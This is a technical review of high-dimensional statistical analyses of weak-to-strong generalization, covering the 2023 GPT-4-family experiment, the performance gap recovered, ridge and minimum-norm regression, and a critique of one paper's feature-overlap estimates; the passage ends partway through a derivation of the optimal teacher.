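# High-dimensional statistical analyses of weak-to-strong generalization

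## The problem and the statistical tools

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained only on labels from a less capable model becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. Researchers at OpenAI, motivated by AI safety, named this phenomenon in December 2023. People steer language models largely by rating their outputs, but these ratings lose their value once the outputs become too complicated for a person to check. Researchers can study an analogous problem today by having a small model supervise a large one and scoring the result against the true labels.

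The less capable model is called the weak teacher and the more capable model the strong student. A pseudo-label is a label the teacher produces for an input whose true label is not used in training. In 2024, theorists began proving when the student outperforms the teacher in models simple enough to solve exactly: linear regression, networks with random features, and linear classifiers with more coefficients than data points. Their proofs use tools from high-dimensional statistics, the study of estimation when there are about as many unknowns as observations, or more.

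### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. They fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on a specific task) with true labels, then used it to label examples outside its training set. Next, they fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels alone. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on true labels, provided the performance ceiling. The weakest teachers were "GPT-2-level", but GPT-2 itself was not in the series, though several later papers imply that it was.

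To score the outcome they introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling's score − teacher's score)

A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment on images, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen modern vision network. It reached 74.9% with true labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

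The main experiments covered three families of tasks, and the results differed widely. On 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, PGR on the puzzles fell as the student grew. The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictors as the training signal for assistants like ChatGPT, so this task is the closest to the safety problem. It also had the worst results, with PGR usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

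Burns and colleagues raised these figures by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did not help in every setting. The theory mostly concerns training without this term, where the student fits only the pseudo-labels.

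In the plain version, students picked up their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best point, which requires true labels, would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Students also agreed with their teachers on more test inputs than the teachers got right, which is possible only if they shared errors. Larger students shared fewer errors with their teachers, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

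How much a student gained depended on the kind of mistakes its teacher made. In one synthetic test, Burns and colleagues gave each teacher a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly, and it barely improved on its teacher. When they instead flipped true labels at random, keeping the label accuracy the same, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme test, they made copying trivial by writing the teacher's answer into every prompt, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

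Experiments on newer models also give uneven results. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found larger gains where the teacher's and student's predictions differed more. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports PGRs of only 11% and 30% for two pairs tested on text from a different distribution than the training text. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a PGR of 23% on chat preferences with the best of the earlier methods they tuned by hand, and 97% with methods that Claude agents discovered. However, one of the agents' best ideas gave no measurable gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

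### The procedure in symbols

The theory papers keep the steps of the experiment but replace the language models with models that can be solved mathematically. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) gives a general form of this setup. Here f is the true function, g is the teacher and h is the student.

1. Draw n inputs from an input distribution P and observe y = f(x) + noise for each. Fit g on these n pairs, then freeze it.
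2. Draw m fresh inputs from P and label each one with the teacher's output g(x).
3. Fit h on those m pairs and nothing else.
4. Score both models against the truth on new inputs from P. The teacher error E(g) is the average of (g(x) − f(x))², and the student error E(h) is the average of (h(x) − f(x))².

The gain is E(g) − E(h), averaged over all randomness in the procedure: both samples, the label noise, and any random features inside the models. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when this average is positive, so a student can still do worse than its teacher on some draws.

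Since a lower error is better, PGR in these terms is (E(g) − E(h)) / (E(g) − E(c)), where c is the ceiling model. The ceiling model's error cannot be negative, so PGR is at least (E(g) − E(h)) / E(g) whenever the student improves on the teacher. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, use this bound to avoid computing the ceiling model's error.

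They also point out that very different student errors can all give a PGR near 1. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.0001 and the ceiling's is zero. A student error of 0.000001 gives a PGR of 0.99, and an error a hundred times smaller gives 0.9999. PGR is even less informative about the error when the ceiling is poor. With a teacher at 0.50 and a ceiling at 0.40, a student at 0.401 scores 0.99 despite its large error. Much of the theory therefore reports the student's error directly, as a function of the teacher's error or of the sample size.

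In real experiments, a further complication is that the student may perform well before the teacher contributes anything. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 52.6% accuracy to label general-knowledge questions for a 14-billion-parameter student. The student reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 87.0% when trained on true labels, for a PGR of 0.97. But the student already scored 79.4% without this training, which alone would give a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, which gives 87%.

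### Why copying must fail

Step 3 trains h to match g, and the true function f does not appear in that step. If the student can represent g exactly, has unlimited pseudo-labels, and fits them without regularization, the best fit is h = g. The training loss is then zero, and the student does not improve on the teacher.

Burns and colleagues noted that in their setup, plain fitting should give a PGR of zero with infinite data. There is some evidence for this at scale. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, including students trained on other models' predictions. Some students beat their teachers, but according to Zeinalpour and Najafi's summary, the advantage shrank towards zero as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

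A student may avoid copying the teacher's mistakes because it cannot represent them. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, deliberately exclude this case by requiring a student that can reproduce the teacher in full, because otherwise the result would be much less surprising. Even a student that can represent the mistakes may not copy them if there are few pseudo-labels, the training objective penalizes large coefficients, or training ends early.

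An obstacle alone is not enough, because it can also block the truth. For a student whose predictions depend linearly on its pseudo-labels, write h = Ag, where A stands for whatever the training stage does to the teacher's function. A line of algebra gives

h − f = A(g − f) − (f − Af)

The first term is the teacher's error after filtering by A, and the second is the part of the truth f that A removes. If the student copies the teacher exactly, A changes nothing and h − f equals g − f. A student that outputs zero everywhere removes all of the teacher's error but also all of f. To beat the teacher, a linear student needs an A that reduces the error by more than it distorts f, which depends on where the error and the truth lie.

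### Bias, variance and ridge regression

Suppose an input's true value is 10, and we run the same training procedure on many independent datasets. Half the runs predict 9 and half predict 13. The average prediction is 11, so the bias is 1. Each prediction is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4. The expected squared error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. This identity holds in general, including when the randomness comes from a model's features rather than its data.

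A student that halved the spread around 11 would predict 10 or 12, with the same bias, a quarter of the variance, and an expected squared error of 2. So a student can outperform its teacher by reducing the effect of randomness in the teacher's training, without any new information about the truth. But the teacher is frozen, so its variance reaches the student as a fixed error, and collecting more pseudo-labels from the same teacher does not average it away.

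Ridge regression is the standard tool for damping. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared residual on the training data; ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to that objective. When the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and the data are plentiful, ridge multiplies the coefficient along a direction with input variance s by s/(s + λ). It therefore shrinks coefficients mainly along directions in which the inputs vary little.

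That selectivity is enough to produce weak-to-strong generalization with just two coefficients. In this example, the inputs have variance 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The true coefficients are (1, 0) but, because of noise, the teacher's are (1, 1), so its error is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. The table gives the result for a student that receives very many pseudo-labels.

| Student's penalty λ | Student's coefficients | Student error |
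|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | (0.94, 0.50) | 0.076 |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.06) | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the student copies the teacher. A moderate penalty halves the spurious coefficient while barely shrinking the real one, and the error falls by more than two thirds. A heavy penalty ruins the fit. This example favors the penalty because the truth lies in the strong direction and the mistake in the weak one. If the two are swapped, with true coefficients (0, 1) and the same teacher, a penalty of 0.25 halves the real coefficient but leaves 94% of the spurious one, and the error falls by only about a tenth, from 4 to 3.6. The theory therefore depends heavily on assumptions about where the signal lies.

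### Minimum-norm interpolation

With more coefficients than training examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the shortest one. Suppose there is one training example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. Any pair (a, b) with 2a + b = 5 fits it, such as (0, 5), with squared length 25, or (2.5, 0), with squared length 6.25. The shortest solution is (2, 1), with squared length 5, and it points in the same direction as the input.

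With penalty λ, ridge regression gives (2, 1) × 5/(5 + λ) on this example, which tends to the same solution, (2, 1), as λ goes to zero. This limit is therefore called "ridgeless" regression. Gradient descent on the squared error also converges to this solution if it starts from zero coefficients, so finding the shortest solution is a by-product of ordinary training.

Now suppose the label 5 comes from a teacher with coefficients (1, 3). The student learns (2, 1), the part of (1, 3) that lies along the input. It misses the remaining part, (−1, 2), because that part is at right angles to the only input. A second input in a different direction would let the student recover the teacher completely. Having too few pseudo-labels therefore filters out part of the teacher, even without a penalty.

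Zeinalpour and Najafi work out when this filter helps. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, both fit by minimum-norm interpolation. The student outperforms the teacher exactly when m, the number of pseudo-labels, lies in a certain range. Below that range the student gets too little signal, and above it the student picks up too much of the teacher's noise. The range can split into two intervals, depending on the noise and on how quickly the input variances decay from one direction to the next. The student is not stronger than the teacher in any ordinary sense, so "weak-to-strong" is something of a misnomer here.

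### Random-feature models

To make one model stronger than another, theorists often change its width. A random-feature model is a two-layer network of the form

w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x) + … + w_Mσ(u_M·x)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, each uᵢ is a random vector that never changes, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The model is nonlinear in the input x but linear in everything that it learns, so the regression tools above still apply. More units mean a richer set of functions.

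Suppose the input x is a single number, distributed symmetrically around zero with variance 1, and the target is |x|. Let σ(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A two-unit teacher that draws u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −2 can represent the target exactly, with output weights 1 and ½. If it draws 1 and 2 instead, both units output 0 for negative x, so its best prediction is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, with a mean squared error of 0.5. If either sign is equally likely, two random weights have the same sign half the time. For a student with ten units, the chance that all ten weights have the same sign is 1 in 512, so the student can almost always represent |x|.

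The student's extra width lets it do better than the teacher, but only if something else keeps it from copying the teacher. The student can also represent the teacher's lopsided function, and will learn it if trained fully on unlimited pseudo-labels. Medvedev and colleagues give their teacher unlimited true labels, so its small width is its only source of error. In their simulations, too, students trained to convergence end up with the teacher's error.

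### From fine-tuning to a formula

Language models are not linear regressions, so connecting these toy models to the 2023 experiment requires an argument. The usual argument is that fine-tuning changes a pretrained network's parameters only slightly, and when the changes are small enough, the output changes almost in proportion to the change in each parameter. For example, a network with one parameter θ might output θ²x and be pretrained to θ = 3. If fine-tuning moves θ to 3.1, the output is 9.61x and the linear approximation gives 9.6x. If fine-tuning moves θ to 5, the approximation fails, giving 21x when the output is 25x.

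While the linear approximation of the network around its starting point holds, fine-tuning is linear regression with the network's gradients at that point as fixed features. Wu and Sahai use this to motivate their model. Moniri and Hassani (2025) call this the kernel regime in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and cite earlier work finding that fine-tuning large models often falls into it.

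The 2023 experiment partly supports the linear theory. Burns and colleagues repeated some of their language tasks with all the pretrained weights frozen, training only a linear classifier on top, and found trends similar to those under full fine-tuning. With true labels, however, the linear classifiers averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When they first fine-tuned the network on pseudo-labels and then trained a linear classifier on true labels, accuracy reached 78%. Fine-tuning on pseudo-labels had evidently improved the features, an effect that a model with fixed features cannot reproduce. The linear theory therefore seems likely to explain the direction of an effect better than its size.

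The last tool is the deterministic equivalent, a non-random formula that a model's random error approaches as the problem grows. A fitted model's error depends on the particular data it received, which makes it hard to say exactly whether the student beats the teacher. This difficulty largely disappears in high dimensions. For example, ordinary least squares with d coefficients, n = 2d examples with Gaussian inputs, and noise of variance 1 has an average error of d/(n − d − 1), which is 1.11 for d = 10 and 1.01 for d = 100. The error of a single run also gets closer to 1 as d grows. In general, if d/n is held at a value γ below 1, the error approaches γ/(1 − γ), which is the deterministic equivalent in this case.

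Moniri and Hassani derive such formulas for ridge regression at both stages, letting the number of coefficients and the two sample sizes grow in fixed proportion. In this limit, the difference between the student's and the teacher's error depends on five numbers: the noise level, the two penalties, and the ratio of coefficients to examples at each stage. The sign of one expression determines whether the student has a lower error than the teacher. The predictions match simulations even at moderate sizes.

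## Variance reduction when teacher and student use different features

A teacher trained on a few noisy labels makes mistakes that depend on the features it uses. A student that uses different features cannot reproduce many of these mistakes, and they average out over a large number of pseudo-labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li et al., 2025) calculates how much this reduces the student's error when both models are capable of the task.

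Suppose the target is x₁, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent inputs with variance 1. The teacher uses x₁ and x₂, and because of label noise it learns 1.1x₁ + 0.3x₂, so its error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The student uses x₁ and x₃. With unlimited pseudo-labels it learns 1.1x₁, because x₂ is unrelated to either of its inputs. It therefore inherits only the teacher's error in the coefficient of x₁, and its own error is 0.01. With only 100 pseudo-labels, 0.3x₂ acts like label noise of variance 0.09, which adds about 0.09 × 2/100, or 0.002, to the student's error because it fits two coefficients.

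### Measuring the two models

Dong and colleagues use the kernel-regime argument described above to treat each model as a linear regression on its own fixed features. Three kinds of quantity describe the teacher and student.

The approximation errors ρ_w and ρ_s are the smallest expected squared errors that a linear function of the teacher's features and of the student's features, respectively, can reach. They would remain even with unlimited noiseless labels. The paper assumes that ρ_s is below ρ_w and that their sum is far below σ², the variance of the label noise.

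The intrinsic dimensions d_w and d_s count the directions in which the features of the weak teacher and the strong student vary. In the theory, each is the rank of the model's feature covariance matrix. In most of their experiments, Dong and colleagues count the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. They cite earlier work in which better pretrained language models had lower intrinsic dimensions, so d_s is often smaller than d_w.

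The correlation dimension d_sw measures overlap. To compute it, rescale each model's features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, take the correlation between every student feature and every teacher feature, square these correlations, and add them up. The result lies between 0 and the smaller of d_s and d_w. In the example above it is 1, for the shared x₁. A partial match counts partially: one teacher feature and one student feature with a correlation of 0.5 contribute 0.25. In matrix form, d_sw is the sum of squared entries of V_sᵀV_w, where the columns of V_s and V_w are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two feature subspaces. (The paper sometimes writes this as a sum of cosines of the angles between the subspaces, but the cosines should be squared.)

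### The variance formula

The teacher trains on n noisy true labels and the student on N pseudo-labels, both by ridgeless regression. With Gaussian features and n > d_w + 1, the variances are

teacher: σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)]

Here variance means the effect of label noise alone. The effect of drawing random inputs goes into the bias.

The proof is short:

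1. On the rescaled features, label noise gives each of the teacher's d_w coefficients an average variance of σ²/(n − d_w − 1). Adding these up gives the teacher's variance.
2. The student fits N pseudo-labels with d_s coefficients. Least squares projects the list of N labels onto the d_s-dimensional space of lists that the student can produce.
3. In a shared direction, the student can produce the teacher's mistake exactly, so the projection leaves it unchanged. This gives the term d_sw, which does not depend on N.
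4. In an unshared direction, the teacher's mistakes on the N inputs are independent of the student's features. Projecting an independent list of N numbers onto d_s dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction d_s/N of its squared length. This gives the second term, which vanishes as N grows.

If the student's features include all of the teacher's, then d_sw = d_w and, by the formula, the student's variance equals the teacher's. This fits the synthetic test by Burns and colleagues in which each teacher had a subset of the student's features and the student barely improved. If instead the teacher's features include all of the student's, then d_sw = d_s. With many pseudo-labels, the student's variance is then about d_s/d_w times the teacher's, and it is lower only because the student has fewer coefficients.

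When both models use identical features, the formula gives no gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi do find gains in that case, but these depend on a shortage of pseudo-labels, which Dong and colleagues rule out by assuming enough data to cover every feature direction. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) is a closer match. It also analyses high-dimensional linear regression, and finds that the student inherits the teacher's variance in the directions it has learned and damps it in the rest. The inherited variance grows in proportion to the number of learned directions.

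The theorem measures the student's error against the true function, but on the same N inputs that the teacher labelled. On fresh inputs, the factor d_s/N becomes d_s/(N − d_s − 1). For d_s = 100, the change is trivial at N = 10,000, from 0.0100 to 0.0101. At N = 150, the factor rises from 0.67 to 2.04, so the student amplifies the unshared mistakes. Dong and colleagues write that the student generally has lower variance once N exceeds d_s, but on fresh inputs N must exceed 2d_s + 1.

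The other limit concerns features that are not Gaussian. The paper extends the formula to them as an upper bound, up to a constant factor, but the proof treats uncorrelated features as independent, which is correct for Gaussian features but not in general. Suppose the student's only feature s is uniformly distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher's only feature is s², shifted and scaled to have the same mean and variance. The two features are uncorrelated, yet the student keeps about 1.6/N of the teacher's variance instead of 1/N. The noise still averages out in this example as N grows.

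### A worked example

Take d_w = 200, d_s = 100, n = 401 and N = 10,000, so that n − d_w − 1 = 200. The table gives the variance of each model.

| Model | Training labels | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 401 true | σ² |
| Student, d_sw = 10 | 10,000 pseudo | 0.06σ² |
| Student, d_sw = 90 | 10,000 pseudo | 0.46σ² |
| Strong model | 401 true | 0.33σ² |
| Strong ceiling model | 10,401 true | 0.01σ² |

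With unlimited pseudo-labels, the two students' variances would be 0.05σ² and 0.45σ², so nearly all of each student's remaining variance is inherited from the teacher. Based on variance alone, PGR is about 0.95 for the first student and 0.55 for the second.

The student with little overlap also has less than a fifth of the variance of the strong model trained directly on the 401 true labels, even though all the information about the truth in the pseudo-labels came from those same labels. The extra information comes from the assumption that both sets of features can express the truth. If so, the truth must lie in the few directions they share, which can be identified from the 10,000 unlabelled inputs. The student in effect estimates 10 unknowns from the true labels, while the strong model trained directly on them estimates 100.

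The formula also implies that the most accurate teacher need not produce the best student. Suppose a second teacher has d_w = 300 and an overlap of 10 with the student. Trained on 401 labels, this teacher has a variance of 3σ², three times that of the first teacher. Its student has a variance of 0.13σ², less than a third of the 0.46σ² for the first teacher's student when the overlap is 90.

### Bias and the performance gap recovered

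For the bias, Dong and colleagues prove only an upper bound:

student's bias ≤ teacher's bias + ρ_s ≤ ρ_w(1 + d_w/(n − d_w − 1)) + ρ_s

The projection in step 2 cannot increase the teacher's systematic error, but the student may be unable to represent part of the true function, which adds at most ρ_s to the error. The bound therefore limits how much error the student can add, but it does not show that the student corrects any of the teacher's systematic error.

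Combining the bias and variance results gives a lower bound on PGR. With q = n − d_w − 1,

PGR ≥ 1 − d_sw/d_w − (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)/d_w − (q/d_w)(ρ_s/σ²) − ((q + d_w)/d_w)(ρ_w/σ²)

The first two subtracted terms are the student's remaining variance as a share of the teacher's variance. The last two grow with q, which increases with the number of true labels. In the worked example with d_sw = 10, let ρ_s = 0.01σ² and ρ_w = 0.02σ². The bound is 0.89 at n = 401 and 0.62 at n = 2,201. Over that range the teacher's variance falls from σ² to 0.1σ², which leaves the student much less noise to remove, while the approximation errors do not change. The student's error still falls, but PGR can drop because the teacher improves faster than the student. A falling PGR is therefore not a reason to collect fewer true labels.

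Dong and colleagues also compare the student with the practical alternative to using a weak teacher, which is to train the strong model directly on the n true labels. They prove a lower bound on the ratio of that model's error to the student's, and this bound first rises and then falls with n. For the same numbers, the bound peaks at about n = 527, where the directly trained model's error is at least 2.4 times the student's. With enough true labels, using the weak teacher does more harm than good, because the student picks up the teacher's approximation error, which direct training avoids.

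Low overlap helps only up to a point, because two models that both predict the truth well must also agree with each other. If two sets of features are completely uncorrelated, the shares of the truth's variance that they explain add up to at most 100%. So when d_sw = 0, the approximation errors ρ_s and ρ_w add up to at least the variance of the truth. One of the paper's cases combines d_sw = 0 with approximation errors that are negligible relative to the label noise. This case can arise only when the truth's variance is also small relative to the noise.

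The paper's informal illustration has the same problem. A car's brand can be recognized from either the logo or the overall design, and the paper suggests that these two sets of features are almost orthogonal. But if both reveal the brand, then the brand is a direction they share, and the teacher's error along it passes to the student. For a single numerical target, the lowest realistic overlap is about 1.

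Real features vary at least slightly in every direction, so their intrinsic dimension is never exactly low. For this case, the paper adds a ridge penalty at both stages and measures overlap by the trace of the product of the two covariance matrices. With the best penalties, the bound on the student's error shrinks as n^(-1/3), and adding pseudo-labels does not remove its leading term. The theorem bounds only the student's error, so it does not show that the student outperforms the teacher.

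### Experiments

The synthetic experiment uses 20,000 independent Gaussian inputs. Only the first 300 affect the target, and their weights decrease from each input to the next. The student uses inputs 1 to 100, and the teacher uses a block of 200 inputs that shares 10, 50 or 90 with the student's. Dong and colleagues ran each setting 40 times and found that the errors followed the formulas.

With noise variance σ² = 0.01 and an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both the teacher and the strong model trained on n true labels, given a moderate n and a large N. As n increased further, the strong model overtook the student. With an overlap of 90, the student still outperformed the teacher but not the strong model. With the noise reduced to σ² = 0.0004, about the size of ρ_s + ρ_w, the student could fail to outperform even the teacher, because little variance was left to remove and the student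 still lost any part of the truth that only the teacher could represent.

This is good evidence for the variance formula but weak evidence about learning, because the target varies much less than the noise. The target's coefficients come from a random unit vector spread over all 20,000 inputs, so the 300 that matter get very little of its length. The target's variance is about (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300)/20,000, or 0.0003, which is about thirty times smaller than the noise. At n = 401, N = 10,000 and an overlap of 10, the student's variance is 0.0006, while a model that always outputs zero would have an error of only 0.0003.

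The choice of inputs adds to the problem. With an overlap of 10, the teacher uses inputs 91 to 290 and misses the 90 most important ones. The ten inputs that both models use account for less than 2% of the target's variance, which is all the student can learn about the target from this teacher. The student's low error comes from removing noise. A fairer test would use a sizeable target that depends mostly on the shared inputs.

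For a real regression task, Dong and colleagues used UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with ages from 0 to 116. They trained on 20,000 images and tested on the rest. The student was a linear model on the frozen features of CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision network pretrained on images with captions. The teachers were linear models on the features of five ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers. CLIP's intrinsic dimension was 443, lower than those of the three larger ResNets but higher than those of ResNet18 (194) and ResNet34 (150), so the stronger model did not always have the simpler features. PGR was higher when the teacher used one of the three larger ResNets. It fell as the number of true labels grew and rose with the number of pseudo-labels, with diminishing returns.

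They repeated the comparison on two classification tasks, for which the squared-error theorem is only a guide. In the first, ColoredMNIST, the model decides whether a colored handwritten digit is below 5. The student used features from DINOv2, another modern vision network, and the teachers used four ResNets chosen for their similar intrinsic dimensions (117 to 128). The second task was to classify the sentiment of phrases from film reviews, with Electra as the student and four small BERT language models as teachers. For this task they fine-tuned the full networks and used the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, so the training involved more than fitting the pseudo-labels. On both tasks, PGR was higher for teachers with a lower ratio of estimated overlap to intrinsic dimension.

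To test the role of noise, Dong and colleagues added random errors to the ages in UTKFace and flipped some of the true labels in the other two tasks in separate runs. PGR rose with more noise on all three tasks. This is the best real-data support for the theory because it changes the noise directly and keeps the models the same.

### The overlap estimate

The comparisons between teachers are much less convincing, because their overlap figures do not measure overlap. CLIP has 768 features and ResNet18 has 512, so the matrices V_s and V_w have different heights and the product V_sᵀV_w is undefined. Dong and colleagues insert a random orthogonal matrix between the two to make the product possible, and argue that this preserves the essential information because the intrinsic dimensions are low.

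A random matrix contains no information about which CLIP feature corresponds to which ResNet feature. If D_s and D_w are the numbers of features, each squared entry of a random orthogonal matrix averages 1/max(D_s, D_w), so the expected estimate of the overlap is d_s·d_w/max(D_s, D_w) regardless of its true value. The version of the paper with a corrected ridge theorem still contains this procedure.

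The reported numbers fit this argument's prediction except in scale. On UTKFace, they are within 0.2% of d_s·d_w divided by the smaller number of features, rather than the larger.

| Teacher | Features | d_w | Reported overlap | d_s·d_w/min(D_s, D_w) | Reported overlap/d_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.64 | 167.9 | 0.86 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 129.97 | 129.8 | 0.87 |
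| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.06 | 301.1 | 0.58 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.52 | 354.7 | 0.58 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.90 | 339.7 | 0.58 |

The last column is the ratio that Dong and colleagues relate to PGR. In the formula for random alignment, d_w cancels, so the ratio depends only on d_s and the numbers of features. It therefore shows almost nothing except whether a network has 512 or 2,048 features. On ColoredMNIST, the reported overlaps are within 8% of d_s·d_w/max(D_s, D_w), so the "overlap" mostly reflects the teacher's width there too.

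The sentiment task has a related flaw. Its features are the gradients with respect to each network's parameters. The procedure samples the same number of parameters from each network and compares them by position, but parameter 500 in the Electra sample has no particular relation to parameter 500 in the BERT sample. The reported overlaps are within about 35% of what random alignment would give, and their ratio to d_w falls steadily as the BERT models get larger. So the results on all three tasks may show only that students of wider or larger teachers had a higher PGR.

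Comparing CLIP with itself shows the error. The true overlap is 443, but a random orthogonal matrix would give about 443²/768, or 256. A valid estimate doesn't require such a matrix, because d_sw depends only on the correlations between the two models' rescaled features across a common set of inputs, and both models had processed the same images. Recomputing the overlaps this way would take little computation and would be a useful check of the theory.

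### Similarity measured from predictions

Goel and colleagues avoid the problem of matching features by comparing the models' outputs. Their measure starts with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own output probabilities. It then corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

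For example, two models with accuracies of 80% and 70% on yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 81%, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5.

Across 180 training runs, the similarity between the teacher and the untrained student had a correlation of −0.85 with the gain from training on pseudo-labels. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the two models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

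They also measure gain as the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, whereas Dong and colleagues' theory concerns the student's advantage over the teacher. On average, the student started at 75.1% and the teacher scored 79.2%. Training on pseudo-labels brought the student to 82.5%, and training on true labels brought it to 86.3%. The average gain from pseudo-labels was therefore 7.4 points over the student's starting accuracy and 3.3 points over the teacher. A dissimilar teacher can increase the first figure simply because its labels carry information the student lacks.

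There is evidence that the student learned some facts from the teacher that training on true labels had not brought out. When the teacher was right and the strong model trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on pseudo-labels was right 42.2% of the time. When the teacher and that strong model were both wrong, the student was right only about 12% of the time, roughly what random variation between training runs would produce. The variance formula does not include this effect because it assumes that the student's features already suffice for the task.

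The correlation mostly compares tasks, because similarity varied mainly from task to task and little between model pairs on the same task. Something else about a task, such as its difficulty for the untrained student, could affect both similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker teachers after some of those teachers' students got worse, which removed cases where a poor teacher did harm. They acknowledge that they have not shown causation, which would require making two models less similar without changing their abilities.

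*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also derives a gain that grows as teacher and student become less similar, in a model of spurious correlations. But *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows why similarity is an unreliable guide to choosing a teacher. The student's performance depends on how much of the teacher's error remains after the student's training, which generally can't be determined from the teacher's raw errors or its agreement with other models on unlabelled data. In the toy example at the start of this section, a teacher that learned x₁ + 0.3x₂ and one that learned 1.3x₁ have the same error of 0.09, but with unlimited pseudo-labels the first produces a perfect student and the second passes on all of its error.

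## The best possible teacher in ridgeless regression

The most accurate teacher need not produce the best student. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) identify the best teacher for a student fitted by minimum-norm interpolation to fewer labels than it has features. This teacher is usually not the true function. Labels with well-chosen errors can make the student more accurate than the same number of true labels would, although under a common assumption about the inputs the improvement is at most a constant factor.

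### The student's error

Each input has p independent Gaussian features with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_p. Rotating the axes puts any Gaussian inputs in this form. The true function has coefficients βᵢ. The teacher, which the paper calls the surrogate, has coefficients tᵢ, which for now can be any numbers, even ones that training could not produce. The student receives N < p inputs, each labeled with the teacher's output plus fresh noise of variance σ².

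The error depends on two quantities:

rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), with τ chosen so that r₁ + … + r_p = N

Ω = (r₁² + … + r_p²)/N

On average, the student learns the coefficient rᵢtᵢ, so rᵢ is the fraction of the teacher's coefficient that it retains. This is the shrinkage factor of ridge regression with penalty τ, so a shortage of labels acts like a penalty. Ω is an average of the retained fractions that gives more weight to the larger ones. The student's error against the truth is approximately

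Σ λᵢ(rᵢtᵢ − βᵢ)² + Ω/(1 − Ω) × [σ² + Σ λᵢ(1 − rᵢ)²tᵢ²]

The first sum is the bias. The rest is variance, which is present even without label noise. The student does not learn the part (1 − rᵢ)tᵢ of the teacher, but this part still affects the labels. To fit the labels exactly, the student adjusts other coefficients, much as it would to fit noise. If U is the second sum and V the variance, then V = Ω(σ² + U + V), because the student's own random error is also part of its prediction error. Solving for V gives the factor Ω/(1 − Ω).

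Ildiz and colleagues prove that the actual error is close to this formula with high probability when p is large and the λᵢ stay between fixed positive bounds. The probability that they differ by more than ε is at most Cp·exp(−pε⁴/C) for some constant C. At p = 500 and ε = 0.1, pε⁴ is 0.05, so this bound is probably above 1 and guarantees nothing, but the measured errors in their simulations with 500 features match the formula.

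### Which coefficients to enlarge

Each tᵢ appears in the formula only through its own square and its product with βᵢ, so the best teacher can be found one coefficient at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

rᵢ(rᵢtᵢ − βᵢ) + Ω/(1 − Ω) × (1 − rᵢ)²tᵢ = 0

tᵢ = βᵢ × rᵢ / [rᵢ² + Ω/(1 − Ω) × (1 − rᵢ)²]

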